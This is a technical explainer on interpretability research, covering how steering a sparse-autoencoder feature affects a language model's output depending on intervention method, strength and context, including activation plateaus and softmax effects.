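# How a Feature's Effect on Model Output Depends on Strength and Context

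## Features, interventions and the question of a stable output effect

In research on how language models work, a *feature* is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program or a legal term. Researchers extract thousands of features, describe each one briefly, and test some of the descriptions by turning a feature up or down while the model runs. If turning up the feature labelled "bridges" makes the model write about bridges, the label looks right.

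Such a test usually uses one strength and a handful of prompts, but people tend to draw a broader conclusion from it, such as that this is the feature that makes the model talk about bridges. Whether a feature has the same effect at every strength and in every context is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires some formal definitions.

### The residual stream and the logits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so after any layer the vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this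 running sum, called the *residual stream*, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An experimenter can use the same channel by adding a vector partway through the stack.

At the top, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

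$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Only differences between logits matter. Adding 3 to all of them changes nothing, while adding 3 to a single one multiplies that token's odds by about twenty.

Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, *layer normalization* rescales the residual vector to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations because it only rescales, though by an amount that varies from one vector to the next. That variation matters in steering because an added vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of a longer residual vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual vector on their prompts at the layers where they intervened. It was about 1,577 in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B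 and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. An added vector of length 10 is therefore more than a quarter of the typical length in Llama and well under one percent of it in Qwen. In Qwen, the average fell to about 840 on the tokens that the model generated, so the same addition was nearly twice as large relative to the residual vector there as on the prompt.

### Rebuilding a state from its features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes extracting features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its search for directions is based on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal states. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. If both are right, a state is a sum of a few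 concept directions from a very large set, and the task is to recover that set.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) attempts this. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes in a state $x$ and computes an *activation* $a_i$ for each feature, a number that is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present. The decoder then rebuilds the state:

$$\hat{x} = b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_F d_F$$

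Here $b$ is a constant vector, $F$ is the number of features, and $d_i$ is the *decoder direction* of feature $i$, the vector that the feature contributes when active. Training pushes the rebuilt state $\hat{x}$ towards the true state $x$ while penalizing large or numerous activations, so most activations end up at zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the rebuilt states accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the true ones. The difference between the true and rebuilt states, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is an error term that no feature explains.

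The encoder and the decoder learn separate weights for each feature. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call the encoder the detecting part and the decoder the generative part. Because one vector detects the feature and a different vector is added to the state, a description of what activates a feature is not guaranteed to fit what the feature adds.

### Ways of intervening on a feature

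Every common intervention on a single feature $j$ moves the state along that feature's decoder direction:

$$x' = x + \delta\, d_j$$

The methods differ only in how they set the shift $\delta$. (For simplicity, let $d_j$ have length 1.)

*Adding* is the simplest intervention. The experimenter picks a number $c$ and sets $\delta = c$, regardless of the feature's original activation. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents as interpretability researchers, defines steering this way, as do Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen.

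*Clamping* sets the activation $a_j$ to a fixed value $v$. *Scaling Monosemanticity* splits the state into its rebuilt part and the error term, replaces $a_j$ with $v$ in the rebuilt part, leaves the error term unchanged and runs the remaining layers on the result. The term $a_j d_j$ becomes $v d_j$, so $\delta = v - a_j$. The encoder never produces negative activations, but $v$ can be negative because the decoder can multiply a direction by a negative number.

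*Rescaling* multiplies the activation by $1 + \gamma$, which gives $\delta = \gamma a_j$. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) applies this rule to single dimensions of a model's activations instead of SAE features, on the grounds that adding a constant ignores how much activations vary between inputs.

*Zero-ablation* removes the feature's contribution, with $\delta = -a_j$. *Mean-ablation* replaces the activation with its average $m_j$ over some set of texts, with $\delta = m_j - a_j$, and *resample ablation* replaces it with its value on another input. Papers on ablating whole model components favor the last two. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls mean-ablation "slightly more principled", because zero has no special meaning for a component's output, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness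 Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean-ablation and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen texts but preserve whatever is constant.

The objection to zero ablation is weaker for SAE features. These features are at zero on nearly all text, and Templeton and colleagues treat zero as the default condition. With fewer than 300 of a million features active per token, the average feature is active on less than 0.03 percent of tokens, so its mean activation over ordinary text is close to zero. Zero and mean ablation differ more when the experimenter takes the mean over a narrow set of prompts on which the feature is often active.

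The table illustrates how much the choice of method matters. It gives the shift $\delta$ that each intervention produces for one feature in three contexts, where the feature's natural activation is 0, 4 and 10. The mean in the last row is the feature's average activation over these three contexts, about 4.7.

| Intervention | Natural activation 0 | Natural activation 4 | Natural activation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
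| Add 5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Clamp at 5 | +5 | +1 | −5 |
| Double | 0 | +4 | +10 |
| Zero-ablate | 0 | −4 | −10 |
| Mean-ablate | +4.7 | +0.7 | −5.3 |

Adding 5 to a feature changes the state by the same amount in every context. Clamping the feature at 5 raises it by 5 where it was absent, raises it by 1 where it stood at 4, and lowers it by 5 where it stood at 10. An experimenter who "turned the feature to 5" and saw the concept appear in one text and fade from another might conclude that the feature's effect depends on context, when the feature had gone up in the first text and down in the second. Averaging hides these changes, since the mean shift over the three contexts is only a third of a unit. Mean-ablation can mislead in the same way, because people describe it as removal even though it raises the feature wherever it was below average.

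The sign problem disappears when the clamp is above the feature's natural range. Templeton and colleagues mostly used such clamps, measuring them in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the training texts. In the example, a clamp at 50 gives shifts of +50, +46 and +40, which are unequal but all upward. Zero-ablation has a different limit because it changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so it can only test contexts that already activate the feature.

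### Input labels and output labels

A feature can be described by the text that activates it (an *input label*) or by what it makes the model say or do (an *output label*). *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature whose input label would be something like "sentences about competition in business and finance". Its output label would be "war", because amplifying the feature promotes words related to war. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two labels, but someone who had only the input label would not have predicted what the feature does.

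Sometimes it is easy to label what activates a feature or what the feature does to the output, but not both. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description.

Most published labels are input labels, since collecting activating texts is routine. People then treat them as output labels when choosing a feature to steer with. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's answers on tasks of this sort. Zero-ablating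 the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Zero-ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though removing the top feature had changed the internal state four times as much. Guo and colleagues chose this case after the fact as an illustration, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how often it does.

### What an output effect depends on

The phrase "the effect of feature $j$" leaves out most of what an experimenter has to decide. A complete statement has five arguments:

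$$E(j, o, s, c, m) = m\big(y_{j,o,s}(c),\; y(c)\big)$$

where $j$ is the feature, $o$ the operation (adding, clamping, ablating, and at which token positions), $s$ the strength, $c$ the context and $m$ the measure. The term $y(c)$ stands for the model's ordinary output in context $c$, $y_{j,o,s}(c)$ for its output under the intervention, and $m$ compares the two.

The size of an intervention also depends on the token positions where it is applied, which are easy to forget. Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature at every token, whereas Guo and colleagues steer only at the last token before the answer, so the same $s$ means a much larger intervention in the first case.

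The questions an experiment can answer depend on how it measures the effect. Guo and colleagues track the log-probability of one chosen answer, which shows the direction of the effect but leaves out every other word. Paulo and colleagues use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It covers the whole vocabulary but is never negative, so by itself it cannot show whether a second intervention reversed the first. They also use it to define the strength of an intervention, so that they can compare features that change the output by the same amount. That is sensible for comparing labels, but it fixes the size of the effect in advance, so the experiment cannot show how the effect grows as the intervention is scaled up. Other researchers score the generated text. In the steering benchmark *AxBench* (2025), a language model grades each steered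 answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The benchmark tries 14 strengths, picks the best one on half of the instructions and reports the result on the other half, so the final score does not show how the feature behaves at the other 13 strengths.

### The stable-meaning hypothesis

Once the five arguments are specified, the everyday claim that a feature "means" something for the output becomes a hypothesis that can be proved false. The hypothesis is that each feature changes the output in one characteristic way, and that strength and context affect only the size of that change. Three tests of this hypothesis follow.

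- The strength test: hold the feature and the context fixed and raise the strength. The same words or the same behaviour should gain throughout.
- The context test: hold the shift fixed and vary the context. The kind of change should stay the same.
- The removal test: take the feature away where it is naturally active. The change should be the opposite of the one that amplification brings.

A fair test must compare actual shifts $\delta$ rather than nominal settings; otherwise the clamping example above would count as a failure of context. Gibberish at very high strength is better evidence of a limit of the method than of a second meaning, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen speak of a switch only where the text stays coherent. Removing a feature without changing the output is weaker evidence than removing it and changing the wrong thing. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of features behind a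 model's personas, avoids ablation because when several features carry the same behaviour, the behaviour remains after one of them is removed.

The hypothesis would hold automatically in a model where everything between the intervention and the logits was linear. A shift $\delta$ would then change the logits by $\delta M d_j$, with the same matrix $M$ in every context. Doubling the shift would double the change, and reversing the shift's sign would reverse the change. Real models have layer normalization, attention and other nonlinear steps on that path. For a very small shift, the change in an output $F$ is still close to $\delta\, d_j^{\top} \nabla F(x)$, where the gradient $\nabla F(x)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each direction at the state $x$. But the gradient depends on $x$, so even a tiny shift can raise the output in one context and lower it in another, and a larger shift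 can move the state to a point where the gradient is different.

Researchers have had good reasons to expect the linear picture to work well enough. The residual stream is additive by design, and the idea that meanings behave like directions is older than transformers. *AxBench* traces it to word vectors of the early 2010s and to image generators that researchers steered by adding "attribute vectors" in 2016. Later demonstrations used SAE features, the most famous being a Golden Gate Bridge feature that led Claude 3 Sonnet to describe itself as the bridge. A less famous feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is closer to a real test, because researchers steered it in both directions. It activates on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers clamped it at three times its maximum activation on correct code, the model made up an error message.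 When they clamped it at minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. Both results matched the feature's label, which the researchers had derived only from texts that activate it.

By 2025 this was a common working assumption. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), for example, states that positive coefficients should introduce or emphasise the concept, and negative ones should "de-emphasise, remove, or even invert" it.

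The demonstrations show real effects, but they test few of the possible conditions. Clamping the bug feature to minus five times its maximum goes far past zero, so the successful test involved reversing the feature rather than removing it. The researchers also adjusted the strength for each feature, typically between −10 and 10 times its maximum, until they saw an interesting effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen object to this practice. They argue that checking a label with one feature at one typical strength covers only a single cell of a much larger grid.

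Poor benchmark results have added to the doubts. On *AxBench*, SAE steering averaged 0.165 out of 2. A vector made by subtracting the average state on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it scored 0.239, and the benchmark's own trained method scored 0.543. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that much of the deficit came from how features were chosen and labelled. When they selected and labelled features using human-tagged forum posts and tuned the strength for each, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but still trailed plain prompting. Neither result settles whether a feature's effect is stable, because a feature with the wrong label can still have a stable effect.

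More direct evidence comes from Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts where it was active, and recorded the change in the logits each time. If a feature had one effect, these changes would line up along a single direction. They rarely did across three types of SAE, including for features that were easy to interpret and that mattered to the model's answer. Some features do behave as the hypothesis says, so *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) treats stability, the consistency of an effect's direction across contexts, as a quantity to measure for each feature and predict before steering with it.

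## Why small changes to a feature may barely move the output

In experiments on real models, small changes to an internal state that comes from real text barely affect the later layers, but past some distance the response rises sharply. Researchers usually call the flat region an *activation plateau*. If the model were purely linear, a very small push would be enough to learn what a feature does. Because of the plateau, when steering at low strength does nothing, the feature may have no role in the output, or the push may have been too small to leave the plateau.

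### The first experiments

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token snippets of web text, changed the residual vector at the last token after the first layer, and let the remaining layers run. In one version, they rotated the vector towards a random target while keeping its length constant, and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions at each angle. When they started from a real vector, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached 40°, which moves a vector by about two thirds of its length. They repeated the test with artificial starting vectors, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and the KL divergence rose immediately.

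Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real state to another instead. They ran two prompts that differed only in the last word, recorded the states $A$ and $B$ after the first layer, and replaced $A$ with a blend of the two. With $F$ standing for the rest of the model up to its last layer, they measured

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

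at 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The model's top predictions were "quiet" and "a". The distance stayed low at first, jumped near the middle, and then stayed high. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it rose in nearly a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream divides into *stable regions*, within which the output changes little, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

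On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models, and it steepened during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so training produces the plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Later experiments did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

In GPT-2 Large, each extra layer between the change and the measurement makes the plateaus flatter and the edge sharper. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Freezing the attention outputs during the interpolation leaves the plateaus almost intact, whereas freezing the feedforward outputs removes them. Layer normalization seems to matter little, since a version of the model without it gives almost the same curves. *Language Model Activations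 Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the effect mainly to feedforward layers. Steering a feature in a middle layer leaves fewer later layers to flatten its effect than steering one in an early layer. When Janiak and colleagues interpolated after the seventh of 28 layers in Qwen2-1.5B, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

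Finlayson and colleagues also moved between two real states along a circle through both, measuring how quickly the output changed at each angle. It changed slowly near each state and quickly in a band between them. Pairs of artificial states with similar statistics mostly had no such band. The height of the band distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

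### Interference and error correction

One explanation for the plateaus starts from superposition, under which feature directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, define *interference* as what happens when a readout along one feature's direction also picks up other active features. For a feature with direction $d_i$ of length 1, the readout is

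$$r_i = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is noise from other features. When few features are active, the noise is usually small, and a layer can remove it by ignoring readouts below some threshold $\theta$, for instance by passing on $\max(0, r_i - \theta)$. No linear readout can do this. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features sharing one dimension. As the features become rarer, a thresholding decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

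A model that also computes with overlapping features, layer after layer, has to keep the noise from accumulating. Heimersheim and Mendel set out to detect this *error correction*. It would explain why small changes fade, even along a feature's direction, because an inactive feature raised by less than $\theta$ looks the same as noise. It also implies that pushes in some directions should leave the plateau sooner than others. A push along a feature's direction goes entirely into that feature's readout, while a random push in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically puts only about one twenty-eighth of its length into any given feature, so it has to be much longer to cross a threshold.

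Plateaus alone are weak evidence for this account. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that a model that works correctly and represents concepts as directions would produce the same results without superposition. According to the reply, the explanation need not involve superposition but does need some kind of error correction. Researchers also disagree about whether small networks compute in superposition when they are trained on tasks meant to require it. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over a network that has to compute 100 features with 50 neurons. One group argued that the network mostly exploits a shortcut when trained in the usual way, and another found that it does compute in superposition when trained with a different loss.

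### Corrected baselines

The prediction about directions is the more specific one, and its first test had a flaw. Heimersheim and Mendel had no list of true features, so they used the direction from the starting state towards another real state, because they expected two real states to differ in a limited number of features. The output changed sooner along these directions than along those towards artificial states.

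Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that moving from $x$ towards a target $t$ both adds the target and fades out the original state, because $x + \alpha(t - x) = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$. SAE features do not subtract the original state, so comparing them with such directions is unfair. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two states other than the starting one. Over about 2 million tokens, these new directions had less effect than the old ones, and the gap between real and artificial targets nearly vanished. Heimersheim and Mendel added a note to their post saying that they had less confidence in the result on directions. The evidence for plateaus around real states did not depend on that result.

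How large an SAE feature's effect appears also depends on the baseline. Lee and Heimersheim pushed along the decoder directions of features that were inactive in the text, and all of them moved the output more than directions drawn uniformly at random. But uniform directions are a weak baseline, because real states vary much more along some directions than others. Compared with the improved baseline, SAE directions had larger or smaller effects depending on the type of SAE and how many features it uses per token. SAEs that use fewer features per token had directions with larger effects.

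### A test of feature-specific error correction

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a feature direction has more effect than a mixture of two feature directions, rather than more effect than a random direction. They hypothesized that a model with error correction responds to individual features and suppresses mixtures, because a mixture looks more like interference.

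They rotated the last token's state after an early layer, layer 2 by default, and measured how far the state moved in the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions they found the angle at which the median response over 30 short web texts crossed a threshold, which they set at half of the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. They did this for each direction alone and for a range of mixtures. After rescaling, so that each direction alone crosses the threshold at distance 1, they fitted the curve

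$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

to the crossing points, where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of the two directions. If only the overall size of the push matters, the points form a circle and $p = 2$. If each direction has its own independent threshold, the curve approaches a square and $p$ grows without limit. Feature-specific error correction requires $p$ above 2.

The geometric argument for 2 as the dividing line is that at $p = 2$ the response is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent directions as the state has dimensions. It therefore cannot respond more strongly to each of thousands of overlapping features than to all the directions between them.

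Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature and three kinds of control. The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

| Direction | Construction | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| SAE | Decoder directions of the 33 most active features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
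| MELBO | Result of a search for directions that move a later layer most | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| PCA | Directions along which real states vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | Uniform over all directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The random-difference control is the strictest, because its directions are built the same way as the contrastive ones and differ only in lacking the shared concept. As the researchers tilted contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. They repeated the contrastive test in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, and with other layers, thresholds, token positions and measures. Mean exponents stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

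The pattern is consistent, but the effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as long as a push along one direction alone to cross the threshold. That is about 5 percent longer at the contrastive median of $p = 2.30$ and about 3 percent longer at the SAE median of $p = 2.19$. If the thresholds were fully independent, the mixture would have to be 41 percent longer.

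Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that their directions only approximate the model's true features, which would pull the exponent towards 2. They checked this in a small artificial network with known features. Exact feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. So the low exponents in language models are compatible with either modest error correction or much stronger error correction along directions that nobody has found yet.

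The SAE result rests on the narrowest evidence, since it comes from one SAE in one model, with features chosen because they were unusually active. The exponent also doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to each direction, because the rescaling removes those differences. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B are less sensitive to SAE features than to a contrastive direction such as English to Mandarin, which changes the late layers at much smaller angles. Their response to SAE features mostly resembles their response to random directions.

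A high exponent is not enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize the exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also say plateaus could reflect general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns slightly unusual states to the set of normal ones without using feature directions.

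### States built from SAE features

If real states were just sums of independent SAE features, a sum of other suitable features should have a plateau too. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* by building such states. In one version, they replaced each active feature of a real state with one that is active about as often, and kept the activation values. In a more careful version, they also reproduced the angles between the strongest feature and the rest. They then pushed 1,000 states of each kind towards random targets and recorded when the final layer had moved by a fixed distance.

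Small changes moved the output least when they started from real states. They moved it at least as much from the carefully built states as from random ones, and more from the simpler built states. SAE reconstruction error explained little of the gap, so the built states probably lack some relationship among features that occur together in real text. When real states were pushed toward other states, the carefully built states gave almost the same results as real ones did as targets, but that experiment used the directions that Lee and Heimersheim criticized.

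This makes the effects of steering harder to predict. Adding a feature to a real state produces a partly artificial one, and small changes near the new state may move the output more than they did near the original. If an experimenter steers with several features at once, or adds a feature that never occurs with the others, the output may be much more sensitive to the last part of the added change.

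### A flat start in KL proves little

Many of these studies measure the output with KL divergence, which starts flat in any smooth model, whether or not it has a plateau. Suppose that an intervention changes the logit of each token $k$ by $\Delta_k$. The divergence of the new distribution from the original $p$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log \sum_k p_k e^{\Delta_k} - \sum_k p_k \Delta_k \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta)$$

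*FishBack* (2026) proves that the terms proportional to $\Delta$ cancel for small changes to a hidden state. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) identifies the remaining term as half the variance of the logit changes under the original distribution. Small logit changes are proportional to steering strength, so KL grows with the square of the strength, and a tenth of the strength gives a hundredth of the KL. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives this quadratic growth directly.

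For example, suppose a model has only two possible tokens, equally likely at first, and steering raises the logit of one token in exact proportion to strength, with no plateau.

| Rise in logit | Probability of that token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.434 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.325 |

If plotted, the KL column would start flat and then climb steadily. Lee and Heimersheim describe their KL curves similarly, as an initial plateau followed by a more linear increase. Giglemiani and colleagues found the problem in GPT-2 itself. When they changed the state linearly just before the unembedding, with no layers left to correct the change, the KL still rose like a step.

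Cosine distance has the same defect, because it grows with the square of a small angle. The distance between late-layer states and the difference between two logits do not, so a flat start in either means that the model really is insensitive there. Janiak and colleagues used both of these measures and found plateaus with each. Giglemiani and colleagues examined late-layer distance in GPT-2 and found that it rises linearly at first, with a slope that varies from case to case. A plateau in this sense is a region of weak response, which fits the finding that gradients closely predict the effects of very small steering steps.

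A KL experiment can still be informative despite the squaring if it includes a comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel applied the same kind of push to real and artificial states and measured both with KL. The squaring applies to both, so it cannot by itself explain why only one curve stayed flat to 40°. Another check is whether KL grows faster than the square of the strength as the push nears the edge. The exponent $p$ also helps somewhat, because an ordinary quadratic response gives an ellipse ($p = 2$). But if the late-layer changes from two directions partly cancel, a mixture needs a longer push, and $p$ rises above 2 without any thresholds. A cosine of about −0.09 between the two changes would be enough to produce 2.3. The cancellation would have to be systematic across hundreds of pairs, and the controls show no sign of it, but they do not rule it out for contrastive directions.

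### Reading a null result at low strength

A null result shows only that an effect is below some size under the conditions tested. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) defines a region of unchanged output only relative to a chosen measure and tolerance. One measure can miss a change that another detects clearly. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers applied noise to models' internal states while the models read one of two sentences. Over a range of noise levels, the models could tell which sentence had the noise and still answered simple questions about the text perfectly, so a test that checked only those answers would have found no effect.

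The size of the added vector matters at least as much. Residual vectors in Qwen3-1.7B are so long that adding a vector of length 10 rotates a typical prompt state by at most about a third of a degree. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used rotations of 20° to 30° in Gemma-2-9B to get text about women or about poverty. The models and layers differ, and steering at every token has a cumulative effect that steering at one token lacks, but finding no effect at a third of a degree is still weak evidence that a feature has none. The strength needed also varies by direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found up to a 70-fold difference in sensitivity between directions, as measured by KL divergence.

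States also differ in how close they are to a boundary. Finlayson and colleagues improved steering from English to Chinese by choosing the strength separately for each state, so that the state landed in the region for the target language. This reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19 percent compared with a fixed strength. A feature that doesn't change the output on twenty prompts at a low strength may therefore change it on another prompt whose state is closer to a boundary.

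A null result is informative when the experimenter reports the shift relative to the length of the state, uses a first-order measure such as a logit difference, and shows that other directions of the same length do change the output in the same contexts. The experimenter can then reasonably say that the feature has unusually little influence in those contexts at that strength. To say that it has no role in the output, the experimenter would have to test strengths beyond the plateau. An effect that appears only at higher strength is consistent with the stable-meaning hypothesis, as long as the words that become more likely there are the same ones that had become very slightly more likely on the plateau.

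## How rising strength changes which words a feature promotes

Once a push is strong enough to leave the plateau, the words it makes more likely can still change as its strength rises. This can happen even in a model with no plateau and no nonlinear layers, where each word's logit changes at a constant rate as the strength rises. Because probabilities must add up to 1, a word whose logit is rising can still lose probability to a word whose logit is rising faster.

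### A constant push on the logits

Suppose that steering with strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha M_z$ to the logit of each token $z$. The number $M_z$ is the push that the token gets per unit of strength, and it does not depend on $\alpha$. Before steering, $e^{\ell_z}$ is proportional to the token's probability $p_z$, so the softmax of the new logits is

$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z\, e^{\alpha M_z}}{\sum_k p_k\, e^{\alpha M_k}}$$

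Steering multiplies each token's weight by $e^{\alpha M_z}$, and the denominator rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z(\alpha)\,\big(M_z - \bar{M}(\alpha)\big)$$

where $\bar{M}(\alpha)$ is the average push, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains as long as its own push is above the average. But the average rises with strength, because steering keeps moving probability to the tokens with larger pushes. (Its rate of increase is the variance of the pushes, which is never negative.) A token with a fairly large push therefore gains at first and loses once the average has overtaken it.

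In an example vocabulary of three tokens, A starts at a probability of 0.01 and has a push of 3, B starts at 0.09 with a push of 2, and C starts at 0.90 with a push of 0.

| Strength $\alpha$ | A | B | C | A and B together | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.67 |
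| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

B's probability peaks at about 0.51 near $\alpha = 1.7$, where the average push reaches 2. Someone who tested the feature at $\alpha = 2$ would say that it promotes B, and someone who tested it at $\alpha = 4$ would say that it promotes A. Both would be describing the output correctly, even though the feature's effect on the logits per unit of strength is the same in both tests. Each unit of strength multiplies B's odds against C by 7.4 and A's odds against B by 2.7.

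The strength test of the stable-meaning hypothesis requires the same words to gain probability throughout, so B fails it even though the hypothesis is true by construction in this model. A fairer version would track the log-odds between pairs of words, which change linearly with strength if the push is constant.

The starting probabilities matter too. A overtakes B at

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(p_B / p_A)}{M_A - M_B}$$

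which is about 2.2 here. In a context where A starts at 0.0001 instead, it would not overtake B until 6.8, and someone testing at $\alpha = 4$ would still name B.

### Bumps, sigmoids and the cost of steering

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves results of this kind for a simplified language model. Its steering vector, like the one in *AxBench*, is a difference of means between texts with and without a target concept.

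The simplified model has no layers. Each context has its own vector, which training can set freely, and a single matrix turns that vector into logits. Concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens, and all the tokens in a context come from the same concept. A token's probability of coming next depends only on whether its concept matches the context's, and is higher when they match. Training is perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of tokens.

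Under these assumptions, the push on a token is its average log-probability in the texts with the concept minus its average log-probability in the texts without it. They call this the token's log-odds. For a token in the target concept it comes to

$$M_z = \ln\frac{a_z}{b_z}$$

where $a_z$ is the token's probability in matching contexts and $b_z$ its probability elsewhere. This is always positive, while the push on any other token is zero or negative. The size of the push depends on the ratio and not on how common the word is. If "happy" has a probability of 0.03 in joyful contexts and 0.003 elsewhere, its push is 2.3. If "ecstatic" has a probability of 0.001 in joyful contexts and 0.00001 elsewhere, its push is 4.6. So the formula suggests that common words for a concept will tend to come first as strength rises, and rarer but more distinctive words will replace them.

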